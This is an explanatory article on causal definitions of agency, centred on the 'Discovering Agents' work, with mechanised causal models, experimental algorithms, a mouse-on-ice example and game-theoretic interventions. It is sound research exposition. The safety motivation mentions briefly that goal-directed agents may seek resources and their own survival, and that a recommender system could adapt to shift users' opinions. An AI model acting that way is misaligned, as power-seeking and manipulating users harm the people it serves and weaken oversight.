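# Defining Agents by How They Adapt: Causal Definitions of Agency and Measures of Goal-Directedness

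## What it means to define an agent by how it adapts

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that acts in pursuit of an end, such as a shopper, a chess program or an animal looking for food. Textbooks mostly stipulate which things are agents. An economist, for example, assumes that a firm maximises profit and works out what it will do. It is harder to tell which things are agents outside textbooks, because many things happen to serve a purpose without pursuing it. Some researchers have therefore looked for a definition precise enough to check by experiment. One line of work bases the definition on adaptation, meaning whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences.

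*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea by comparing a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The rock's size is optimal for blocking the pipe, and the firm's price is optimal for making a profit. But if customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably set a different price, whereas if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and no longer block it.

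*Discovering Agents* uses this contrast to define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...". A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The paper presents this as the first formal causal definition of agents. The abstract of the 2023 version, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and reprinted in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), adds the qualification that the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

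They wanted to detect agents for two reasons. The first was safety. In his forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton wrote that his team was particularly concerned about agents pursuing a goal their designers did not want. They add in the paper that goal-directed behaviour can go wrong in situations the designers did not anticipate, and that agents with different goals may all seek resources and their own survival, since both help with almost any goal. The second reason was practical. Researchers already used causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do, but they had to mark by hand which parts of the diagram were an agent's decisions, often without much justification. Mistakes in this step could lead to mistakes in the safety analysis.

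The definition is close to an older notion, equifinality, which means reaching the same end from different starting points or by different means. A commuter who takes the train, switches to the bus when the trains stop and walks when the buses stop shows equifinality. So does the firm, which changes its price to keep its profit up, but not the rock, which has only one way of blocking one pipe. In the loosest sense, even a marble shows equifinality, because it ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever on the side it is released. The adaptation definition concerns whether the rule for acting would change if the old rule stopped working.

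### Moved by reasons

Kenton and colleagues write that agents are systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons". They take this central phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was writing about what makes it true that something has beliefs and desires.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its physical make-up. From the design stance, one ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. People constantly do this with one another. Dennett finds that it also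 works on clams, chess computers and, modestly, thermostats. He even reports that an electrician explained lightning protection to him by saying that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

Dennett counts any system as a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour, "whatever its innards" (abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). He had already held in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for explaining and predicting it.

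The electrician's lightning suggests that the intentional stance can easily have some success with things that few people would call agents. Kenton and colleagues keep the idea that agents act for reasons but change the test. On their account, an agent picks an action because it "expects" the action to bring about an outcome it finds desirable. The quotation marks are theirs, and the definition doesn't require conscious thought. An agent that acts for this reason would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. An experimenter can in principle test this by making such a change and observing what the agent does. Kenton and colleagues call their account either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett.

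### A causal model of a mouse

Causal models are the standard tool for claims about what would happen under a change. Kenton and colleagues illustrate their causal model with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse reaches the side it headed for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

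Three variables describe one run. *D* is the direction the mouse chooses, *X* is the square where it ends up, and *U* is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, so the graph here is *D* → *X* → *U*. There is no arrow from *D* to *U* because the mouse's direction affects whether it gets the cheese only through its final position.

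Structural equations supply the detail that arrows leave out. Each one computes a variable from its direct causes and a chance term from outside the model. For the mouse they are:

- *X* = *D* if the mouse keeps its footing (probability 0.75), and the opposite square if it slips;
- *U* = 1 if *X* is the square with the cheese (the right-hand one with probability 0.9), and 0 if it is not.

An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. A hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant. If the experimenter picks up the mouse and sets it down on the right, written do(*X* = right), a constant replaces the first equation and the arrow from *D* to *X* disappears. The mouse then gets the cheese with probability 0.9 whatever it had chosen. Seeing the mouse on the right is different, because that is evidence that it chose to go there. A soft intervention swaps in another equation,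 which may still depend on the same causes. Polishing the ice until the mouse keeps its footing only a quarter of the time is a soft intervention on *X*. The mouse's final position still depends on its choice, but it now usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is just a direction, or the probability of choosing each direction. Its utility, the score it tries to maximize, is *U*. Heading right gives an average utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 and heading left gives 0.30, so the best policy is to head right.

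A causal influence diagram shows all this with three kinds of node. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's announcement of the work, draws decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and chance variables, which follow their equations, as circles. For the mouse, *D* is a square, *X* a circle and *U* a diamond. A decision has no equation of its own because the agent's policy determines it. Solid arrows stand for causal influence, and dashed arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. If the mouse could smell the cheese, the diagram would include a circle for the scent with a dashed arrow to *D*, and the policy would become a rule such as heading towards the stronger smell. With several decision-makers, each with its own squares and diamonds, the model becomes a causal game.

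*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, shows how to use such diagrams to work out, among other things, which changes in the environment affect an optimal decision. All such results assume that the squares and diamonds are in the right places, and the adaptation definition is meant to determine by experiment where they belong.

### Before or after the policy is settled

The effect of polishing the ice depends on when the mouse can find out about it. If the experimenter polishes the floor for every trial, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 by heading right and 0.70 by heading left. Over many trials, a mouse that learns from experience comes to head left. If the experimenter polishes the floor only once, without warning, after the mouse has formed its habit on the old ice, the mouse heads right as usual and gets the cheese with probability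 0.30.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call the first a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. They work out the effects of a pre-policy intervention by changing the game and then solving it, and those of a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then changing it.

The running example has two decision-makers, a worker and an employer. The worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university. The employer's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. The employer gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If a lottery decides who goes to university, and the employer knows this when it sets its hiring rule, education carries no information about temperament. The employer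 then gains 0.5 on average by hiring an applicant and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so its best rule is to hire everybody. The result can be much worse for a worker if someone sends them to university without the employer's knowledge. In one equilibrium of the original game, no worker goes to university, so the employer may have a rule that rejects every graduate without losing anything by it. Under that rule, the worker who was sent to university would be rejected.

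This scheme assumes that either every agent knows of a change in advance or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends it to more complex combinations.

Under the adaptation definition, only a pre-policy intervention can reveal an agent. A mouse that slips on freshly polished ice it had no way of knowing about fails to adapt, just as the rock does. The change must also be large enough to alter which action is best. If the mouse's chance of keeping its footing falls only from 0.75 to 0.6, heading right still has an expected utility of 0.58, against 0.42 for heading left, so a perfectly rational mouse behaves as before. To represent such experiments, Hammond and colleagues give each rule in the model, including policies, its own mechanism variable, and treat a pre-policy intervention as an intervention on one of these variables.

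The policy is obvious in a diagram but may be unclear in a physical system. Commenting on Kenton's post, Ryan Carey, one of Hammond's co-authors, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on a prior division of the variables. He added that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he sees it as reflecting a decision by evolution.

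Training shapes a neural network much as evolution shapes the reflex. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input, so that its outputs score better on some task. Once training ends, the network is a frozen policy, meaning its weights no longer change. Its rule for acting is then fixed, much like a thermostat's once it leaves the factory, so it is unclear whether any adaptation belongs to the network or to the process that produced it.

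### Testing for change and scoring predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, interpret agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction. Formal accounts have made that "as if" precise in two ways. Some, including the adaptation definition, test whether a system's policy would change if the policy's consequences changed. Others take the behaviour as given and score how well we can predict it by assuming that the system is maximising some utility function. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and other co-authors defined in 2024, is one such score. The scoring approach is closer to Dennett, who treated predictive success as the only criterion, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness, while the test for change gives a yes or no.

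In arguing for their own approach, Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier member of the scoring family. In 2018 Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg proposed that a system is an agent to the extent that citing an objective compresses a description of its behaviour. First, Kenton and colleagues object that this account considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent, because the rock's size is just what the objective of blocking the pipe would predict. Second, they object that it can't detect agency when there are few possible behaviours. The mouse's choice between left and right takes one bit to record, and mentioning the cheese can't shorten that record. Yet the mouse would go left if the cheese were usually there and it had the chance to learn this.

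## Causal models that include the mechanisms themselves

The diagram *D* → *X* → *U* describes one run of the mouse on the ice. It can't represent the claim that the mouse would head left if the cheese were usually on the left, because that claim links the mouse's policy to the rule for placing the cheese, and the diagram has no variable for either. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a variable for every rule, as Hammond and colleagues do, and call the result a mechanised structural causal model.

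### A variable for every rule

Object-level variables stand for what happens in one run, so *D*, *X* and *U* are all object-level. Each gets exactly one mechanism variable, which Kenton and colleagues write with a tilde over the letter. Its value is the rule by which the object-level variable depends on its object-level causes. For the mouse:

- *X̃* is the ice. Its value is the probability *p* that the mouse ends up on the side it headed for, 0.75 in the example.
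- *Ũ* is the placing of the cheese. Its value is the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right, 0.9 in the example.
- *D̃* is the mouse's policy.

A single number can describe the ice only because the mouse is equally likely to slip whichever way it heads. In general, the value of a mechanism variable is a full table of probabilities, so *X̃* could also be a rule under which the mouse always ends up on the right.

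The model has three kinds of edge. Object-level edges are the ones the diagram already had, *D* → *X* and *X* → *U*. Functional edges run from each mechanism variable to the object-level variable it governs, as in *X̃* → *X*. Mechanism edges run from one mechanism variable to another, and they are the ones that can reveal an agent. Once all three mechanisms have values, the probability of a run is a product with one factor for each object-level variable:

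P(*d*, *x*, *u*) = P(*d* | *D̃*) × P(*x* | *d*, *X̃*) × P(*u* | *x*, *Ũ*)

The mechanism variables matter only when somebody changes a rule. With the rules unchanged, a mouse that always heads right keeps its footing and finds the cheese with probability 1 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, the same as in the model without those variables.

In a 2002 article on influence diagrams, the statistician Philip Dawid had already attached a parameter variable to each ordinary variable. According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that there could be links between the parameter variables but did not consider them. His *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) surveys the many ways of reading causal graphs and suggests that the cleanest uses extra, non-random nodes to indicate interventions. In mechanised models, by contrast, some of the added variables can respond to others.

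A rule is harder to set or measure than an event, so Kenton and colleagues suppose that the mouse plays many times and can adapt only from earlier trials. To set *X̃*, the experimenter changes the ice for every trial. To measure *D̃*, the experimenter watches which way the mouse heads over a large number of trials (strictly, an infinite number) after its learning has settled. Moving the mouse by hand in one later trial sets only *X*.

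### Edges into the mouse's policy

There is an edge from the ice to the policy if changing *p* alone can change what the mouse does. Suppose that the mouse learns to head whichever way is more likely to get it the cheese. Heading right succeeds with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and heading left succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. The difference between them simplifies to

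(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

so the mouse heads right when this product is positive and left when it is negative. With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9 the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. On the polished ice, where *p* = 0.25, it is −0.40 and the mouse heads left, which gives the edge *X̃* → *D̃*. If the ice stays as it was and the cheese moves so that *q* = 0.1, the product is again −0.40 and the mouse again heads left, which gives the edge *Ũ* → *D̃*. No mechanism edge runs the other way, because neither the ice nor the placing of the cheese changes when the mouse changes its habits.

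Both edges run against the order of events. In each trial the mouse chooses first and finds the cheese last, yet the rule for the cheese influences the rule for choosing. MacDermott and colleagues call this backwards causality. It doesn't require the future to influence the past, as Kenton and colleagues show with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. They first draw two rounds separately, so that every arrow runs forward in time. The reward rule affects the reward in round one, which affects the policy in round two. They then leave the events of round one out of the graph, which shortens this path to a single arrow from the reward rule to the later policy. Finally they merge the two copies of each rule into one variable, which gives an edge from the reward rule to the policy. The mouse's edges summarise many trials of learning in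 the same way.

### Policies that depend on each other

Mechanism edges between two decision-makers have a longer history. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, symposium paper 2001, journal article 2003) introduced strategic relevance. Decision A is strategically relevant to decision B if the person making B needs to know the rule behind A to choose well.

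In their example, Alice is thinking of poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree, which blocks her view of the ocean. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor, because it affects the chance that the tree dies. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because he sees the state of the tree and the poison can kill it only by making it sick.

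Someone who sees another person's action may still need to know the rule behind it. Koller and Milch also describe a card game in which one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first player's betting rule, because the second player learns nothing about the card from a bet if the first player bets on every card.

Koller and Milch give a test for strategic relevance that uses only the graph. It adds an imaginary extra cause to the other person's decision and checks whether that cause could still affect the decision-maker's utility once her own choice and everything she observed are held fixed. Hammond and colleagues extend the test to all variables, including those that nobody decides. In the mouse's graph, an extra cause attached to either *X* or *U* can still affect *U* when *D* is fixed, so the test gives the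 same two edges as the calculation. But the test shows only that a rule matters for some choice of numbers. If a coin toss placed the cheese on every trial, *q* would be 0.5 and no change to the ice would give the mouse a reason to change direction.

Under Koller and Milch's test, two decisions can each be relevant to the other. If two players move at the same time and both moves affect both players' payoffs, each player needs to know the other's decision rule, so the edges between their policies form a cycle. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow cycles among mechanism variables, but not among object-level variables, where the arrows describe the events of a single run.

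When mechanisms depend on each other in a loop, their equations may have no solution, one solution or several. Hammond and colleagues' hiring example has at least two. The worker gains 5 from getting the job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. In one solution, the worker never goes to university and the employer hires only workers without a degree. In another, the worker always goes and the employer hires only graduates. In both, neither side can do better by changing only its own rule.

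Hammond and colleagues handle this by replacing the equation for each policy with a "rationality relation". Given the values of the other mechanisms, the relation returns a set of acceptable policies, such as all the best responses, instead of a single policy. One can then ask whether something holds in every equilibrium of the game, for example whether going to university would help the worker in all of them. Kenton and colleagues keep ordinary equations and assume that exactly one solution exists under every intervention.

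The choice of rationality relation can also add or remove edges. For example, if a worker's policy only has to be best in situations that can actually arise, the share of people who are hard-working is relevant to it, because when nobody is hard-working it doesn't matter what the policy prescribes for hard workers. If the policy has to be best in every situation, the share is irrelevant because the worker already knows their own temperament. Kenton and colleagues make the stricter assumption that agents choose optimally in every situation.

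### What the mouse wants for its own sake

The ice and the cheese both have an edge into the mouse's policy, but for different reasons. The mouse wants the cheese itself. It cares about its position, which the ice affects, only because the position determines whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two cases by cutting links in the graph and checking which of the policy's responses remain.

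They cut links with structural mechanism interventions, which change a variable's rule so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese on every trial, wherever it ends up, *U* no longer depends on *X*. If the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square on every trial, *X* no longer depends on *D*. As with the polished ice, the change has to apply to every trial so that the mouse can learn about it.

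A mechanism edge *W̃* → *Ṽ* is terminal if it passes two tests:

- *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* after structural mechanism interventions have stopped *W* from affecting its children, the variables that it directly influences.
- *Ṽ* no longer responds to *W̃* after structural mechanism interventions have stopped *V* from affecting any of its children.

The edge from the cheese rule to the policy, *Ũ* → *D̃*, passes both tests and is therefore terminal. *U* has no children to cut off, so the policy still responds to changes in the cheese rule. To cut *D* off from its only child, *X*, the experimenter carries the mouse to the right on every trial. The mouse then has no reason to head one way or the other, wherever the cheese is, so its policy does not change when the cheese rule does.

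The edge from the ice to the policy, *X̃* → *D̃*, isn't terminal. The only child of *X* is *U*, so the experimenter cuts the link between them by feeding the mouse wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care which square it reaches, so it stops adapting when the ice becomes more or less slippery.

The product (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) gives the same answer. Placing the cheese by coin toss also makes *U* independent of *X*, and it sets the second factor to zero, so neither direction is better, whatever the value of *p*. If the mouse slips on the ice half the time, the first factor is zero, whatever the value of *q*.

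Both arguments rely on the mouse not changing direction when the two directions are equally good. Kenton and colleagues assume this explicitly. Their agents choose among the best decision rules by a fixed order of preference, so they never switch without a reason. A real mouse might change direction anyway, and an experimenter could mistake this for a response.

The test that cuts off *V* is meant to exclude rules that change without serving any purpose. It makes a difference in Kenton and colleagues' example of a system that recommends content to a user. The system's score is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the number of actual clicks. If the designers fitted the model to data on past users, a change in how people react to content would change the model, and with it the rule for the score. So there is an edge from the rule for people's reactions to the rule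 for the score. The score has no children, so there is nothing to cut, and its rule keeps responding. The edge therefore fails the test, which is the right result because the score isn't choosing anything.

Kenton and colleagues use terminal edges to label the variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal edge and a utility if its mechanism sends one, so in the mouse's graph *D* is the decision and *U* is the utility. Their algorithms first have to find the edges by experiment, then apply this rule.

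### Independent causal mechanisms

Much work on causality in machine learning assumes that there are no mechanism edges. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one variable's mechanism doesn't change any other mechanism, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. The standard example is altitude and temperature. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere, so what a researcher learns about that law in one country applies in the others.

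The mouse breaks both parts of the principle. Changing the ice changes the mouse's policy. The policy also carries information about the other mechanisms. An observer who sees a well-practised mouse head left can infer that exactly one of *p* and *q* is below 0.5. If the observer also knows that the mouse usually doesn't slip, they can infer that the cheese is usually on the left.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any agent's policy and for any mechanism that is strategically relevant to one. The ice is therefore an exception, even though it obeys ordinary physics, because changing it can change the policy of an animal that walks on it. They argue that methods relying on the principle are limited to systems without agents. The principle is likely to fail, they say, in sociological data and in data generated during training by reinforcement learning agents, which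 are trained by reward. Hammond and colleagues likewise note that game-theoretic models violate the principle, and they reserve the name "independent mechanised graph" for the extreme case in which no decision rule depends on any other mechanism.

How serious the violation is depends partly on how much detail the model includes. In the bandit example, the link between the reward rule and the policy is an ordinary chain of events when the graph shows every round, and becomes a link between mechanisms only when the graph omits those events. A modeller who included the whole history of learning, and treated the learning procedure as a fixed rule, might be able to keep the principle. But the model would be much larger, and the mouse's policy would be one more consequence of the mouse's past.

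Kenton and colleagues assume a weak form of the principle, in which only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. Ordinary mechanism edges can still run into the mechanisms of other variables, as the recommendation system shows, and they can undermine a safety analysis. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had proposed scoring the system on predicted clicks so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions, and their diagram, which has no mechanism variables, supports that conclusion. But if the designers fitted the click model to past users, a path runs from how people's opinions shift, through the rule for the score, to the system's policy. The system would then adapt to how its recommendations change people's minds, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as influencing users in a goal-directed way. The diagram without mechanisms also fits a system whose predictions come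 from some other procedure, for which the conclusion may hold. Kenton and colleagues therefore trust such an analysis only when no mechanism other than a decision's has an incoming edge.

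## The procedure for finding agents from experiments

The mouse's policy can be analysed on paper because a formula gives its best direction for every state of the ice and the cheese, which shows which mechanisms influence the policy. An experimenter studying an unfamiliar system has no such formula and has to intervene on the system and record the effects. Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms for this. Algorithm 1 turns the experimental results into a mechanised graph and marks its terminal edges. Algorithm 2 uses that graph to identify which variables are decisions, which are utilities and which belong to the same agent. Algorithm 3 does the reverse, turning a finished diagram of agents into the mechanised graph it implies.

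### Drawing the mechanised graph

Algorithm 1 starts with leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether a variable *W* directly influences a variable *V*, the experimenter keeps every other variable fixed, sets *W* to two different values, and compares the resulting distributions of *V*. If the distributions differ, the algorithm draws an edge from *W* to *V*. If they don't, the experimenter repeats the comparison with other values of *W* and of the fixed variables, and rules the edge out only if no combination makes a difference.

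Since everything else stays fixed, *W* can affect *V* only directly. An edge in a causal graph represents a direct effect, so with complete results the procedure always gives the right graph, even when some variables influence each other in a loop.

The mouse's model has six variables, the three object-level ones and their mechanisms, which makes thirty ordered pairs to compare. Seven of them turn out to be edges:

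| The experimenter changes | and keeps fixed | What happens | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mouse's direction, from left to right | the ice (*p* = 0.75) | its chance of ending up on the right rises from 0.25 to 0.75 | *D* → *X* |
| the mouse's position, from left to right | the cheese rule (*q* = 0.9) | its chance of getting the cheese rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | *X* → *U* |
| the policy, from "always left" to "always right" | the ice and the cheese rule | the mouse heads right | *D̃* → *D* |
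| the ice, from *p* = 0.75 to 0.25 | the direction (right) | its chance of ending up on the right falls from 0.75 to 0.25 | *X̃* → *X* |
| the cheese rule, from *q* = 0.9 to 0.1 | the position (right) | its chance of getting the cheese falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | *Ũ* → *U* |
| the ice, from *p* = 0.75 to 0.25 | the cheese rule (*q* = 0.9) | the policy changes from right to left | *X̃* → *D̃* |
| the cheese rule, from *q* = 0.9 to 0.1 | the ice (*p* = 0.75) | the policy changes from right to left | *Ũ* → *D̃* |

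The other twenty-three comparisons show no difference. For example, there is no edge from *D* to *U*, because the direction stops mattering once the experimenter has fixed the position. The experimenter also needs to try several backgrounds, because if a coin toss placed the cheese during the test of the ice, the experimenter would miss the edge from the ice to the policy.

Algorithm 1 then sorts the edges into object-level, functional and mechanism edges. It stops with an error if some object-level variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism, or if an edge runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The second kind of error could easily arise with people. Roman Leventov, commenting on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, pointed out that humans can switch policy in response to a single event. An experimenter who tested such a person would find an edge from the event to the policy,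 and the algorithm would return an error instead of identifying an agent. The mouse doesn't trigger this error because it can adapt only from earlier trials, so nothing that happens in a later trial affects its policy.

Finally, Algorithm 1 applies the two tests for a terminal edge to each mechanism edge. It marks the edge as terminal if the policy ever responds while the experimenter has cut the influencing variable off from its children. It removes the mark if the policy ever responds while the experimenter has cut the decision off from its children. The cheese edge gets a mark and keeps it, but the ice edge never gets one, because a mouse that gets cheese everywhere ignores the ice.

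Algorithm 1 gives the right graph for any system with a mechanised causal model, rational or not, as long as the experimenter can carry out structural mechanism interventions on every variable. Interpreting the edges, however, requires assumptions about agents.

### From edges to agents

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. For each terminal edge, it labels the variable at the receiving end a decision and the variable at the sending end a utility. All other variables are chance variables. It then assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other variables, regardless of the edges' direction. The result is a game graph, the diagram of squares, diamonds and circles used for causal games, with a different colour for each agent.

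The mouse example has a single terminal edge, *Ũ* → *D̃*. So *D* becomes a square, *U* a diamond and *X* a circle, and *D* and *U* belong to the same agent. This is the diagram the example began with, now supported by experiments.

The grouping matters when a system makes several decisions. Kenton and colleagues take an example from Langlois and Everitt (2021), in which an agent moves twice and a human can override either move. The rule for the utility has a terminal edge into the policy for each move, so the algorithm puts both moves in one group and finds one agent. An ordinary mechanism edge also runs from the rule for overriding the first move to the policy for that move, because an agent that knows how the human tends to interfere can usually do better by allowing for it. Langlois and Everitt had drawn the policy itself as a decision, with an arrow into it from the override, which could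 suggest that the agent sees whether the human will override it before it moves. The mechanised graph makes clear that the policy can respond to the rule for overriding, but the move can't respond to a particular override.

The procedure can also find that a system contains no agents. Suppose *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *Z*, and none of the three mechanisms responds to another. Then there are no mechanism edges, and so no terminal ones, and Algorithm 2 returns the causal graph *X* → *Y* → *Z* with no squares or diamonds.

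### From a diagram back to the mechanisms

Algorithm 3 is for a modeller who already has a game graph and wants to know which experiments would confirm it. It gives every variable a mechanism. Then, for each decision, it applies Koller and Milch's graphical test for strategic relevance, as Hammond and colleagues extended it to all variables. The test looks for an open path from an extra cause of a variable *V* to the agent's utilities, given that the decision and the agent's observations are known. Two rules determine which paths are open:

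- A path is blocked at a known variable if the path leads through it, or out of it in both directions.
- A path is blocked at a variable where two of its arrows meet head to head, unless that variable or something it influences is known.

If an open path remains, Algorithm 3 draws an edge from *V*'s mechanism to the policy. It makes the edge terminal if *V* is one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect *V* without going through another utility. For the mouse, this gives the same two edges into the policy as the experiments, and only the one from the cheese rule is terminal. The pseudocode omits the condition that *V* must be a utility, though the text and the proofs include it. Taken literally, it would make the ice edge terminal too.

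*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* uses these paths to measure how robust a mechanism edge is. The measure is the smallest number of object-level interventions that guarantee that the policy need not depend on the mechanism, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. For the ice and the mouse's policy, the number is one, because fixing whether the mouse gets the cheese is enough.

Kenton and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 to a game graph gives back the original. Applying Algorithm 2 and then Algorithm 3 to a mechanised graph gives back the original only if every mechanism that receives a mechanism edge also receives a terminal one. A game graph shows who decides and what they want, so it can't represent a link between the mechanisms of two variables that nobody decides. The recommender below has such a link.

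### What the correctness theorem assumes

The main theorem applies to a system that really is a causal game, with agents, decisions and utilities. It states that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the true game graph exactly, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent, if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Links from decisions to the utilities they affect join all of an agent's decisions and utilities into one group, and never join them to another agent's.
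2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent chooses optimally in every situation. This implies that the agents learn of each change and can respond to it properly.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent picks among them by a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

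The first assumption is needed because, without it, a system could have two unrelated sets of decisions, and no experiment could show whether they belonged to one agent or two. Kenton and colleagues consider this assumption the restrictive one and the others more benign. For example, two agents that share a utility violate it, and the procedure treats them as one agent.

The fifth assumption guarantees that the experiments are strong enough. If an experimenter could vary the ice only between *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.9, the mouse would never change direction, and the experimenter would find no edge from the ice to the mouse's policy. The experimenter would still identify the mouse as an agent from experiments on the cheese, but the mechanised graph would be incomplete.

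The proof uses this freedom to construct a simple experiment. The experimenter picks a decision and a utility that it affects, and makes each later variable on a path between them copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision, which is 0 or 1. An optimal agent chooses 1. Then the experimenter reverses the utility's rule, and the agent chooses 0. With the mouse, this means removing all risk of slipping and putting the cheese always on the right, then always on the left. If the decision no longer affects anything, all policies are equally good and the third assumption keeps the policy unchanged, so the edge passes both tests and is terminal. Only utilities can send such an edge, because changing the rule of any other variable can't make a policy better or worse once the experimenter has cut that variable off from its children.

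The proof must also show that the algorithm never wrongly identifies something as a decision. This takes only a line or two, because the fourth assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. The theorem therefore gives experimenters little protection against false positives unless they already know that the fourth assumption holds.

In the abstract of the published version by Kenton and colleagues, "under certain assumptions" refers to these five conditions. The abstract also includes the qualification "given a set of variables" because the algorithms start from variables that somebody has already chosen.

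### Weaker conditions

The assumptions are demanding, especially that of optimal choice. Kenton and colleagues add that Algorithm 2 will find any particular decision under much weaker conditions, though it may then also label as decisions some variables that aren't. The conditions are:

- The model includes either a utility that the decision affects or a variable on the way to it.
- That variable matters enough to the agent for its mechanism to shape the agent's behaviour.
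- The experimenter can change mechanisms in ways that alter the best policy for controlling that variable.
- The experimenter makes the changes in such a way that the agent's policy can respond.

Suppose, for instance, that the experimenter doesn't know about the cheese and records only the mouse's direction and final position. Polishing the ice still makes the mouse change direction. Because *X* now has no children in the model, the algorithm treats the edge from the ice as terminal. It therefore correctly labels *D* a decision but wrongly labels *X* a utility, and the experimenter would conclude that the mouse just wants to be on the right.

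Kenton and colleagues list these conditions without proof, and the list seems incomplete. A mouse might always head for the side where the cheese usually is, even when the experimenter is going to carry the mouse to the right-hand square anyway. Its policy would still respond to the cheese rule when its direction has no effect, so the edge would lose its terminal mark and the algorithm would miss the decision. Something like the third assumption is needed to exclude this case, at least for the experiments that cut the decision off.

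Experiments of this kind are also hard to carry out on real systems. In the discussion of the post by Kenton and colleagues, Leventov argued that they had not given a valid method for discovering agents from empirical data, partly because a modeller often can't intervene on a mechanism. If the modeller also can't observe the mechanism except through the variable it governs, he wrote, it is purely a product of the modeller's imagination. In the same discussion, Everitt accepted that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. For him, the main value is that one could run the experiment in principle, which grounds the reasoning even if nobody runs it. Kenton and colleagues reason in this way in the paper's own examples. They specify a system, work out how it would respond to each intervention, and compare the resulting diagram with one that other researchers had drawn or might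 draw.

### An actor and a critic

Reinforcement learning programs often split the learner into two parts. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the program acts once, with six variables:

- *Q* is the critic's output, a list with one estimate for each possible action.
- *A* is the actor's action.
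- *S* is the state that results from the action.
- *R* is the reward, which depends on the state.
- *Y* is the critic's estimate for the action that the actor chose, written *Q*(*A*).
- *W* is the critic's score, −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the estimate equals the reward.

In this model, the actor's only goal is to follow the critic's advice, so it tries to make *Y* as large as possible. It doesn't directly try to increase the reward.

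In the mouse example, the action is a direction, the state is a square, and the reward is 1 for cheese and 0 for none. On the original ice, heading right brings an average reward of 0.70 and heading left 0.30. If the actor tries both directions often enough for the critic to learn about them, the critic scores best by estimating exactly these averages. For heading right, an estimate of 0.70 scores −0.21 on average, while an estimate of 0.50 scores −0.25. The actor then heads right because that direction has the higher estimate.

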